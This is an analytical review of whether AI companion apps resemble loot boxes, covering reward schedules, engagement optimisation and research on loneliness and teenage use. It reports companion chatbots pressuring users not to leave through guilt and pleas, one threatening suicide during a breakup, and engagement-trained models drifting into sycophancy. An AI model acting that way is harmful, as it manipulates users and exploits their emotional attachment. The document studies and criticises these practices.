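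Paradot is harder to classify because the tester's level sometimes rose suddenly without explanation. The app may well follow a fixed rule, but users who can't see the rule can't predict the reward, so a new level would feel to them more like a prize on a variable-ratio schedule. The effect might fade if users worked out the pattern, but a short walk-through can't show whether they do.

A relationship level, like a pity timer, gives people a reason not to quit partway. If a level takes 100 messages, a user who has sent 90 would waste that progress by leaving for good, as would a player close to a guaranteed prize.

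But reaching a level involves no chance. The user can't get lucky and reach it on the third message, and if the rule is clear, they know the hundredth will count. If uncertain rewards are what make loot boxes gripping, levels should be much less gripping.

In another way, levels may be harder to leave. A pity timer goes back to zero when the player wins, so she can stop then without losing progress. Relationship levels accumulate, so the progress a user would give up by leaving grows with each one. The level belongs to one character, so a user who switches to a new character or a rival app starts from the bottom. A short break may not set the user back, since Rauh and colleagues don't report that levels fall while the user is away.

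Loot-box studies measured what people spent on random items, so they offer little help in judging how much this matters. Loyalty schemes and long-running role-playing games, in which players also build up a character over months, might be better comparisons. Rauh and colleagues' annotators disagreed, among other things, about whether locking features behind a user's level counts as a dark pattern.

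### Which of these apps minors can reach

Replika is for adults only. When the DIGILAW testers entered an age under 18, it refused the sign-up and blocked the email address, and clearing the browser's data didn't help. Character.AI, with a minimum age of 16 in these tests, and Snapchat's My AI, with a minimum of 13, also refused sign-ups below those ages. Both then accepted the same email address with an older age, although Character.AI first required the testers to clear their browser data or take another extra step.

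Checks like these mainly stop children who tell the truth the first time. When testers later hinted while chatting that they were younger than they had declared, Character.AI and My AI continued the conversation. Replika asked whether the user was over 18, with yes and no as the options.

There is little evidence on who uses the apps with random draws. The Information reports that Talkie's core users are young people and that it has been among the most downloaded AI apps in the United States. "Young people" could mean fourteen-year-olds or students in their twenties. Rauh and colleagues don't report age limits for the five apps they studied or how many minors use them. They cite a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of 1,060 American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so regularly, but those figures don't measure how many had ever seen a card draw.

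The clearest figures for minors are for Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which has hardly any of these features. The DIGILAW report cites an Austrian estimate from 2024 that 28% of 11- to 17-year-olds, and 41% of the girls, used My AI. Snapchat pins it to the top of the chat list, where it is hard to overlook. The testers describe daily rewards and levels only in Replika, and they found that My AI did little to promote Snapchat's paid subscription.

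Nomi, the plainest of the five apps in the Dublin audit, has an in-app currency but no games, levels or shop. If a teenager becomes dependent on Nomi or My AI, card draws and relationship levels can't be the reason. Nomi's character still pleaded with the tester not to leave. Any unpredictable reward in an app like this has to come from what the chatbot writes.

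## Unpredictable praise and affection in the conversation itself

A chatbot can answer the same message in different ways. Its language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, then repeats this until the reply ends. If the boy writes on two evenings that he has had a bad day, he may get a long, tender reply on one and a brisk question on the other, without anyone at the company having chosen which he gets when.

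Many apps also let users replace a reply. On Chai, a companion app with millions of users, a button regenerates any reply the user dislikes. This part of a conversation most resembles a loot box, because each press brings one draw and the result appears within seconds. If every new reply had a 50% chance of pleasing a child, he would be on a random-ratio schedule and would need two presses on average. But unlike a casino, the company has little reason to keep him pressing. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) treated each press as a sign that the first reply had failed, and proposed using the presses to train a system that picks better replies.

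Other replies vary because of the character. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people about romantic relationships they had with AI companions as young adults. One woman's companion on Character.AI had been created by another user, who based it on a book character with a mental illness. It seemed gentlemanly at first, but later told her she looked like an idiot and objected to the dress she was wearing to a party. Another woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she said yes.

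### What a variable-ratio schedule would need

M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon argued in 2025 that varying replies could make chatbots addictive, and compared the uncertainty to that of a slot machine. For this to be a variable-ratio schedule, the user has to do something identifiable to get the reward, and the reward has to fail to come some of the time. The user's behaviour also has to change when the schedule does. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes the related point that the theory behind such schedules concerns a subject who wants a reward and can decide how hard to work for it, so being startled or delighted by a rare event isn't enough.

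In a game with loot boxes, the rewarded action is buying a box. In a conversation it could be sending a message, writing a longer one, confiding a secret or opening the app, and the app may respond warmly to each of these at a different rate. For example, a user may get a loving reply to one message in three on average, which is a variable-ratio schedule, but get one every time she says she is sad, which is continuous reinforcement.

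The closest match in Chen and Hiniker's interviews comes from a 23-year-old woman whose AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued. She then had to work to win him back. Arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, so she often reached a paywall while trying to make up with him. Here the action is writing to him, the reward is his affection, and she may have to pay for more attempts.

Even this case is uncertain, because she didn't say whether winning him back depended on luck. If a good apology always worked, she was persuading him rather than gambling. She may also have been writing to end something unpleasant, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. The girl buying draws has no anger to escape from, and if she stops, she just doesn't get the hero.

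Researchers could test the claim directly by giving three groups of adults the same chatbot and making its replies warm every time for one group, every second time for another, and half the time at random for the third. After a few weeks, they would make all the replies flat and count how many messages people sent after that. The last two groups would have had the same amount of warmth, so any difference between them would come from its unpredictability.

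Users' own accounts give the claim little support so far. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. It reports that these accounts fit two of the features on the 2025 list, agreeable replies and immediate ones, but it doesn't single out unpredictable replies. One person blamed the unmatched variety of new responses, but was talking about using AI to search for information. Reddit users may not notice what keeps them writing to chatbots.

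### Companions that are warm every time

Most companions seem to be warm nearly all the time, which is a bigger problem for the claim. Shen and colleagues attribute dependence on chatbots to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. One user with low self-esteem described enjoying endless compliments from someone who was there around the clock. Shen and colleagues call this positivity "predictable and resolute". One of Chen and Hiniker's participants turned to her companion more and more because she could count on him to take her side.

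Consistent warmth is much closer to continuous reinforcement than to a slot machine. The theory predicts that once the warmth ends, a user who always received it will stop seeking it sooner than one who received it only sometimes.

Many people find it hard to give up chatbots. Of the 197 Reddit entries that mentioned symptoms, 45 (23%) described relapse. Of 28 entries about trying to break the habit, 13 described the attempt as helpful and 15 as unhelpful. One user repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still couldn't stop using it.

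Constant and occasional rewards would both predict that people return to a companion app after deleting it. A rat that had got food for every press would also press the bar again after a week away. The persistence that occasional rewards produce is measured by extinction, in which the rat goes on pressing the bar and no food comes. Deleting an app is different because the user knows the warmth is still there, and finds it on going back. To tell the two reward schedules apart, researchers would need to see what users do when a companion turns cold while they are still writing to it.

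Steady warmth may also keep people using a companion for reasons that have little to do with reward schedules. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises an argument by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School that attachment theory, which describes how people give and receive care, best explains these relationships. On this view, a companion that is always there when the user is upset could create a strong bond without any unpredictability. A user with such a bond might keep writing to a companion that had turned cold, out of worry or grief. A simple reinforcement account wouldn't predict this in someone who had been rewarded continuously.

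Defenders of the slot-machine comparison can reply that some warm messages are still better than others. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion would suddenly bring up a small detail she had mentioned days earlier or even longer ago, which made her feel he had really remembered it. She couldn't predict when this would happen, even if all his other messages were kind.

Suppose an ordinary kind reply is worth 1 to the boy, and one reply in ten is special and worth 5. He comes to expect the average, 1.4. An ordinary reply is then 0.4 worse than expected and a special one is 3.6 better, so the prediction error never settles at zero, even though every reply is kind. He would notice at once if all warmth stopped, but if only the special replies stopped, he would need 29 ordinary ones in a row before he had reason to suspect a change, by the same 5% rule used for missed rewards.

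This makes the comparison with loot boxes more plausible for a user who keeps hoping for another extraordinary message than for one who wants dependable comfort. But it also makes the claim much less specific to chatbots, since a friend's jokes and the songs on the radio vary in quality too. If some variation in quality is enough, nearly everything people enjoy has a variable reward schedule, and the schedule can't explain why companion apps would be especially risky.

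Another difference from a loot box is that the girl can't ask the game for the hero she wants, but the boy can ask his chatbot to say how much it missed him, and it probably will. He may value the message less because he had to ask. If so, he partly wants the affection to be unprompted, and sending more messages is a poor way to get that.

### Could engagement training teach a chatbot to hold back?

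A company might create an unpredictable schedule of rewards without meaning to. In engagement optimisation, software learns from users' behaviour which replies keep them talking. If people wrote more to a chatbot that was sometimes distant, the software might learn to produce distant replies, even if no designer had thought of it. Whether it could learn this depends on what the system scores.

Chai's 2023 experiment is an early example. Irvine and colleagues started with a small language model trained on novels and other literature. They trained a second model to predict whether a reply would engage the user. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the second model picked the one the user saw. In live tests, this selection lengthened conversations by up to 70% compared with the same chatbot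 without it, and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

Picking the best of several drafts makes rewards more regular. Suppose half of the chatbot's possible replies would strike the user as warm. If the app showed one at random, the user would get a warm reply half the time. If the app drafts four and shows a warm one whenever there is one, the chance rises to 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). Under the 5% rule, two flat replies in a row would then suggest that the warmth had stopped, instead of five.

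A system like this would have difficulty learning to withhold warmth, because a flat reply immediately makes users more likely to stop writing, while any benefit comes later. Suppose, as an invented example, that a warm reply keeps the user writing 90% of the time and a flat one 85%, but a warm reply straight after a flat one feels like a relief and works 98% of the time. A system that scores each reply separately will always choose the warm one. A system that scores pairs of replies will favor a flat one followed by a warm one, which keeps 83% of users (0.85 × 0.98), over two warm ones, which keep 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Over twenty replies, alternating would keep about 16% of users and constant warmth about 12%.

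Even then, the system would have learned to alternate, which is a predictable pattern. It would learn to be unpredictable only if unpredictability itself kept more people talking. Chai's model received at most the last 256 tokens of a conversation, or roughly 200 words, so it couldn't have coordinated distant replies on Monday with loving ones on Tuesday. But it could have learned to end replies with a question or a cliffhanger, since these get an answer straight away.

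Newer systems can optimise for outcomes beyond the next reply. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) reports that, in simulated five-turn conversations, a system that learned from a score for the whole conversation did better on that score than systems that didn't adapt in this way. Language models played the users and judged whether they were satisfied. The paper also warns that optimising each reply separately can make the whole conversation worse. Outside chatbots, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes training a recommendation system to get users to return to the platform later, a goal that a companion app could also adopt.

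The most relevant test comes from Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 things that users might do after a reply, from thanking the chatbot to coming back days later. They could then choose replies to encourage any mixture of these behaviors and observe the results in simulated conversations.

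Choosing replies only for their predicted effect on later returns raised predicted retention by 0.78 percentage points, less than half the gain from a mixture of 26 signals. The predictions hardly differed from one possible reply to the next, which makes sense, since a single reply rarely determines whether someone comes back days later. Choosing replies only because users were likely to agree with them achieved 95% of the mixture's gain. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues treat the result as a form of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

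When Zhu and colleagues optimized for retention, the easy gains came from being agreeable, which is closer to continuous reinforcement than to a slot machine. But their simulations would probably have missed a reward schedule that takes weeks to work, because they used another model to predict from a single conversation whether the user would return. They also tested a trained version on real users, and it significantly improved long-term retention. That version learned partly from signs of users' welfare, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a company optimized only for retention.

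Training did produce some unwanted behaviour. One version ended up repeating a filler word, and another more than doubled the length of its replies without adding much content. These failures support the general worry that optimisation can have unplanned results, but neither version had learned to ration affection.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a commercial companion had learned to do so. Rauh and colleagues' audit focused on the apps' interfaces, not on how conversations develop. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) comes closer, using real conversations with companion chatbots to estimate how each platform systematically responds when users disclose that they are vulnerable. One tentative finding is that Replika gives more advice to users who are strongly attached to it. Researchers could use similar transcripts to check whether warmth becomes rarer, or harder to predict,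 as users grow more attached.

### Messages that discourage users from leaving

Researchers have better evidence about what companions write when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises an audit of companion apps and a series of preregistered experiments, in which the researchers committed to their analysis in advance. For the audit, a language model played the user, chatted briefly with each of six apps and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. The researchers looked for replies that used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

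The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps. Across all 1,200 farewells, including Flourish's, the rate was 31%.

These replies are unpredictable in one sense, since a Replika user who says goodbye gets a plea about three times in ten. But the researchers used a new profile for every Replika conversation and chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Some characters may plead every time and others never, so a user who sticks with one might find its replies to goodbyes predictable.

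In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion built for the study and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit, chosen at random. In a later experiment, 1,137 other adults saw similar exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table gives the averages.

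| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

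Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that such tactics increased engagement after a goodbye up to 14-fold. That figure is for the promise of one more thing, and it is so large partly because people sent almost no messages after a polite farewell. In absolute terms, the promise kept people for about 80 seconds longer, which could still add up for someone who says goodbye to a chatbot several times a day.

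Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger helped explain why people answered the other messages, often just to push back. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. De Freitas adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay once they suspect manipulation.

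De Freitas and colleagues contrast these tactics with technologies that persuade people through rewards, and their results support the distinction. A reward makes people repeat the action that came before it. The plea comes after users say goodbye, so if it were a reward, they should learn to say goodbye more often. A reinforcement schedule also needs repeated experience to work, but each person in the experiment had only one conversation with the chatbot. In another experiment with 1,160 adults, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. The experiments are good evidence that a companion can manipulate people into staying, but they don't show that intermittent rewards keep people there.

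Like a loot box, the promise of one more thing offers contents that the user can't see yet. If a companion made the promise every night and the message was only sometimes worth waiting for, the rewards for staying after a goodbye could follow a variable-ratio schedule. An experiment with a single conversation can't test whether this happens.

Some pressure to stay is too regular to be an unpredictable reward schedule. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app called Cute AI that begs users not to leave and offers them two options, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". If the same two options appear every time, they work through guilt rather than surprise.

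Chen and Hiniker's interviews show what such pressure can be like in a longer relationship. Companions ended nearly every exchange with a question. One woman said goodbye to her companion before deleting the app, and the conversation made her doubt her decision. When the woman whose companion was a character from a book tried to break up with it, the chatbot threatened to kill itself. She said this scared her a lot, and that she was now afraid to try another AI relationship.

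All of these participants were adults, and those in the main goodbye experiment were 42 on average. De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents among the groups that future research should study. Adolescents may find it harder than adults to ignore a companion app's pleas to stay, but these experiments didn't test that.

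## What is known about harm to companion-app users

The goodbye experiments show that a companion can keep adults typing for another minute or so, which is hardly a harm in itself. Critics of companion apps usually worry about more serious harms, which vary from critic to critic. A teenager might spend too much, lose control over how long she chats, become emotionally dependent on a character, grow lonelier, see less of her friends, lose sleep, or reach a crisis. The evidence differs a great deal between these outcomes, and most of it comes from adults.

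| Possible harm | Evidence from adults | Evidence from minors |
|---|---|---|
| Overspending | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| Loss of control over use | Users' accounts, questionnaires, one trial | Users' accounts |
| Emotional dependence | One large trial, surveys | Surveys |
| Loneliness | Several trials, with mixed results | Hardly any |
| Less time with friends | One large trial, surveys | Surveys |
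| Lost sleep | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| Acute crises | Individual cases, users' posts | Individual cases, surveys |

Loot-box researchers have studied spending more than any other outcome, but companion-app researchers have barely looked at it. The trials described below measured moods, attachment and social lives, not purchases. MiniMax's accounts are consistent with a small group of heavy spenders on Talkie, but they don't show whether such a group exists or how old its members are. Companion-app researchers have studied sleep just as little. One trial's wellbeing questionnaire included an item about waking up rested, but the trial reported only combined scores.

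### A warmer chatbot and sadder goodbyes

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's warmth makes people more attached to it. They gave 2,028 British adults a chatbot to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly, by altering the activity inside the language model. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version and to conversations about either personal matters or British politics.

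People with the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and their desire to have an AI companion in future was also about 6 points higher. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points.

About 23% of participants became sadder at parting from their chatbot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. Warm chatbots led to the pattern in one more person out of every 23 than cold ones did. Among people who had a warm chatbot and talked about personal matters, it appeared in one more person out of every 11 than among people who had neither a warm chatbot nor personal conversations.

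This is good evidence that a design choice can increase attachment, but weaker evidence about emotional dependence, which means reliance that a person finds hard to reduce. Someone can feel sad at the end of a chat and still stop easily. The sadness also rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. A moderately warm version produced the most attachment, and the warmest one put some people off.

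The warm versions had no detectable effect on wellbeing compared with the cold ones. The difference in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Loneliness and social connection were better with the warm versions by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

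### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Comparing warm chatbots with cold ones would not reveal any effect that both have. To measure the effect of chatting itself, researchers need a comparison group that does something else.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students each had one daily task: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, writing one sentence in a journal, or chatting with Sam, a chatbot built to be an ideal supportive friend. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

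Chatting with the chatbot Sam reduced students' loneliness no more than journaling did, but it left them in a less negative mood. The researchers stress that they didn't find the chatbot harmful. After the study, students who had texted a person were more likely to continue than those who had chatted with Sam, which isn't what one would expect if a supportive chatbot were unusually hard to stop using.

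*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found little effect after three weeks with a commercial companion. The study assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day on either Replika or *New York Times* word games. The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives. But only 155 people finished, and a trial of that size can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more.

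For the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The group that chatted with AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family.

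This is the strongest evidence that talking to a chatbot can displace human company. But a trial this large can detect effects as small as 0.05 standard deviations, which may be too small for most users to notice. The control group also had no daily task, and people who go over their problems every evening might feel worse whether they do it with a chatbot, in a diary or alone. Fréget made a suggestion similar to Osmonbekov's, that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. Adding a group that wrote about personal matters, as Li's trial did on a small scale, would help to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on problems.

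The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab can't settle whether chatbots harm their users, because everyone in it used one. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to type or to talk to one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. In the revised paper, neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

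The first version of the paper reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent chatting. But that adjustment undoes the balance created by random assignment, because voice made people chat for longer, an average of about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore an unusually keen text user, while six minutes was ordinary for voice.

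People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer did worse on all four measures. Heavier use might have harmed them, or lonelier people might have chatted more. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion all evening.

Some experiments have found a clear benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas and three colleagues, reports that companions eased loneliness about as well as contact with another person. Timing may explain most of the conflict with the longer trials. Li told 404 Media that people feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. In the same article, another researcher, Dunigan Folk, likened chatbots to "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than friends.

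### Users who chose their companions

People who seek out a companion app may react differently from trial participants, who chat because researchers ask them to. Studies that follow people who chose to use a companion are therefore useful too, even though they lack random assignment.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who at the second survey were using chatbots more intensively, confiding in them more or treating them more as companions spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

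These data show only a very weak link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing through less time with people. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less of that time went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a difference in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced friends or whether people with fewer friends chatted more.

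About a quarter of the people who answered the second survey (108 of 439) had stopped using chatbots altogether. This suggests that many users can give up a companion, although heavier users were less likely to answer the second survey, as in the loot-box follow-ups. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them. Whether they had mainly wanted companionship made no clear difference.

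In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Elizabeth Dunn report a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became more isolated. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore better than the evidence that chatbots make them lonely.

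Some lonely users may even benefit from companion apps. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users had higher wellbeing, especially those who were very lonely. This link has the same weakness as the links to harm, since people who were already doing better might have been more willing to try a companion.

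Dependence is easiest to see when a company changes the product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes how Replika users reacted on Reddit when the company removed erotic roleplay. Compared with ChatGPT users after a similar update, they wrote with more sadness, and more of them felt they had completely lost their companion's personality. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, car or game character, though less than a pet. Such grief shows attachment but not whether unpredictable rewards produced it, since a person can also mourn a pet that was affectionate every day.

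### Teenagers

These trials all studied adults, some of them students just out of school. Research on younger users consists mostly of one-time surveys, which have the same problem as those of loot-box buyers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, calls longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited".

The review does cite one follow-up study, of Chinese adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. The 3,843 participants had an average age of 13, and the share classed as dependent rose from 17% to 24% between the two surveys. The study covered reliance on AI in general, which can include homework, so a child who depended on a romantic character might fare differently. Still, the result agrees with the better of Folk and Dunn's two measures in suggesting that distress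 comes first.

A one-time survey suggests where some of that distress may come from. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who reported more emotional abuse also reported more anxiety and more emotional dependence on AI. The paper's tentative explanation is that these adolescents look for responses that are predictable, immediate and free of judgement. If so, they depend on chatbots for nearly the opposite of a slot machine's unpredictable rewards. But the survey included no questions about why they used AI.

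Surveys of ordinary teenagers are more reassuring about friendship. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) found that AI doesn't appear to be replacing friends for most of the 1,009 British teenage users surveyed. A small group used companions much more intensely. In Common Sense Media's survey of 1,060 American teenagers, presented by Michael Robb, most put human friendships well ahead of AI companions. Almost two in five companion users said they had used skills in real life that they had practised with a chatbot, such as starting a conversation or apologising.

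These are teenagers' own judgements, and a fifteen-year-old may not notice that she calls her friends less than she did a year ago. ASU's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes the worry that teenagers who take difficult conversations to a chatbot won't learn to have them with people. The researchers support this with examples from young people, not with a measured effect. Any such effect would probably take years to appear, and the longest studies of companion users have mostly followed adults for one year.

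### What Reddit posts can show about addiction

Much of what researchers know about losing control over chatbots comes from Reddit. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries and found three types of addiction: to fictional roleplay, to a relationship with a companion, and to endless questions and answers. The types matter for treatment, since finding a substitute activity seemed to help people hooked on roleplay in particular. They also matter for the comparison with loot boxes, because people who compulsively ask a chatbot factual questions aren't waiting for it to show affection.

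*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. It sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian, and looked for signs of behavioural addiction in the descriptions. Those of romantic partners often showed people using the chatbot to manage their mood (38%) and becoming strongly attached to it (15%). Disruption of daily life and offline relationships was more typical with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

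That is surprising if affection is what makes the apps hard to stop using. People who want a coach may report more disruption because they are often already failing to meet their goals. Agarwal and colleagues inferred the signs from posts and did not diagnose anyone.

The bigger problem is that the people who post may not be typical users. Shen and colleagues searched for discussions of addiction, so they were bound to find people who thought they were addicted. The Character.AI community on Reddit has 1.5 million members. If only one in a thousand had lost control of their use, those 1,500 people could easily supply 334 entries, and the entries might look the same if the rate were one in ten. Posts can show that a problem exists and how it feels, but not how common it is. Agarwal and colleagues' sample is skewed further because they kept only the more popular posts from that community, and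 popular posts may well be dramatic ones.

Posts about teenagers have the same limits. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) groups Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers' overreliance on companions into 53 topics, including attachment, harm to schoolwork and the replacement of friends. Teenagers who enjoy a companion for a month and then lose interest have little reason to post about it.

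Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an analysis of Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users before and after they started using the app. Their later posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. However, people may start using a companion app just as their lives are getting worse, in which case these signs would have increased anyway.

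Questionnaires could provide the missing numbers, but their results depend heavily on the threshold for counting someone as dependent. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users that classed 76% as lightly to moderately dependent. That category is too broad to identify the few users who need help.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious allegations concern suicides. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her fourteen-year-old son. She alleged that the app's characters drew him into an emotional and sexual relationship, that he came to depend on them, and that the company failed to protect him when he wrote about suicide. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths. A 2025 suit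 against OpenAI made similar allegations about ChatGPT after a sixteen-year-old's suicide.

The main claims in these cases were about what the chatbots wrote, how human they seemed and which safeguards were missing. Garcia's complaint described the app as fostering dependence, but random draws and reward schedules were not central to it. Even if every allegation is true, the cases are evidence about dangerous conversations more than about loot-box-like features.

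Lawsuits also can't show how often such crises happen, or how many of these young people would have had one without a chatbot. Adolescents who turn to AI for emotional support report more thoughts of self-harm than other adolescents. They are also more likely to have been bullied or to come from disadvantaged families, so some were probably in danger before they started using the app.

### Predictable and unpredictable warmth

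To test the comparison with loot boxes, a study would have to vary how predictable a companion's rewards are while keeping the amount of reward the same. None of the trials above did that. Fang and colleagues varied the voice and the topic, and the trials on loneliness compared a chatbot with something else. Kirk and colleagues came closest, but they varied the amount of warmth, and each person had the same setting in every session.

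People became attached to the warm versions anyway, so a companion apparently doesn't need to ration its affection for users to feel sad when it is gone. This trial doesn't show whether rationing would make them sadder or make it harder for them to stop using it.

Kirk and colleagues' method could test the effect of predictability, because it lets researchers set the AI's warmth separately for each session. They could compare warmth on random days with the same amount of warmth in a regular pattern. A group with medium warmth every day wouldn't be a fair comparison, because medium warmth produced the most attachment in the original trial, so the groups would probably differ even if predictability had no effect.

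## Which loot-box findings carry over to companion apps

The argument from loot boxes to companion apps has four premises:

1. Buying loot boxes harms children.
2. The randomness of the contents causes the harm.
3. Companion apps give out rewards that are random in the same way.
4. Young users of companion apps resemble young buyers of loot boxes, and the harm would take a similar form.

All four have to be true for loot-box research to predict harm from an app. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴). Even if the argument fails, the apps could still harm children in ways that have nothing to do with random rewards.

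### Do loot boxes harm children?

Follow-up studies make it plausible that gambling-like features in games lead some teenagers to gamble. The evidence of harm is weaker, because the Belgian study counted gambling of any kind and very few of the Spanish pupils showed signs of a gambling disorder.

Garea and colleagues argue that the link between loot-box spending and problem gambling matters whichever causes the other. Even if loot boxes don't cause gambling problems, a disproportionate share of their revenue comes from people with such problems. This claim needs much less evidence than a causal one, and it carries over to companion apps fairly well. Distressed people seem more likely to turn to chatbots, so a company that sells card draws to companion users may be taking money from vulnerable teenagers even if the draws don't make them lonelier. That would be a good reason to object to the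 draws, but not a reason to expect them to cause emotional dependence.

### Is randomness the cause?

The best evidence that randomness matters comes from comparing loot boxes with purchases whose contents the buyer knows. Among the young adults Brooks and Clark studied, only spending on loot boxes predicted later gambling. In the survey of adults by Etchells and colleagues, problem gamblers had spent an average of £23.21 on loot boxes in the past month and £11.65 on other things in games. That was 4.5 times as much on loot boxes as people without gambling problems had spent, but only 1.3 times as much on other things.

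The main counterevidence is that adults' spending on card packs, whose contents are also random, had almost no link with gambling problems. Randomness may be necessary for such a link, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

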